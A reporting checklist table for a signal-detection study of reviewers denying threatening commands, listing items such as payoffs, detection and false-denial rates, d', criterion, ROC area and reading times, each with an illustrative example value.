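| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff matrix | Base pay, the payoff for each of the four outcomes, delays and how many decisions count | $40 bonus; $0.80 lost per miss and $0.20 per false denial, on 50 of 100 decisions; no delays |
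| Threat frequency | The true frequency and what reviewers knew about it | 20%, stated in advance |
| Instructions | The full text, the definition of a threat, the comprehension check and any feedback | Full text in an appendix; feedback in practice only |
| Detection rate (H) | Threats denied out of threats shown, overall and for each threat | 835 of 1,300 (64%) |
| False-denial rate (F) | Safe commands denied out of safe commands shown, overall and for each command | 666 of 5,200 (13%) |
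| Sensitivity (d') | The estimate and its interval, allowing for repeated answers | 1.50 (1.35 to 1.65) |
| Criterion (c) | The estimate, its interval and the best value for these payoffs | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.51); best value 0 |
| ROC curve | The curve from the reported probabilities and the area under it | Area of 86% |
| Reading times | The median for each group and the share of very fast answers | Median 14 seconds; 3% under 2 seconds |
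| Payoff earned | The average result, the best attainable at this d' and the best possible without reading | $3.89 lost; $3.63 at best; $8.00 without reading |
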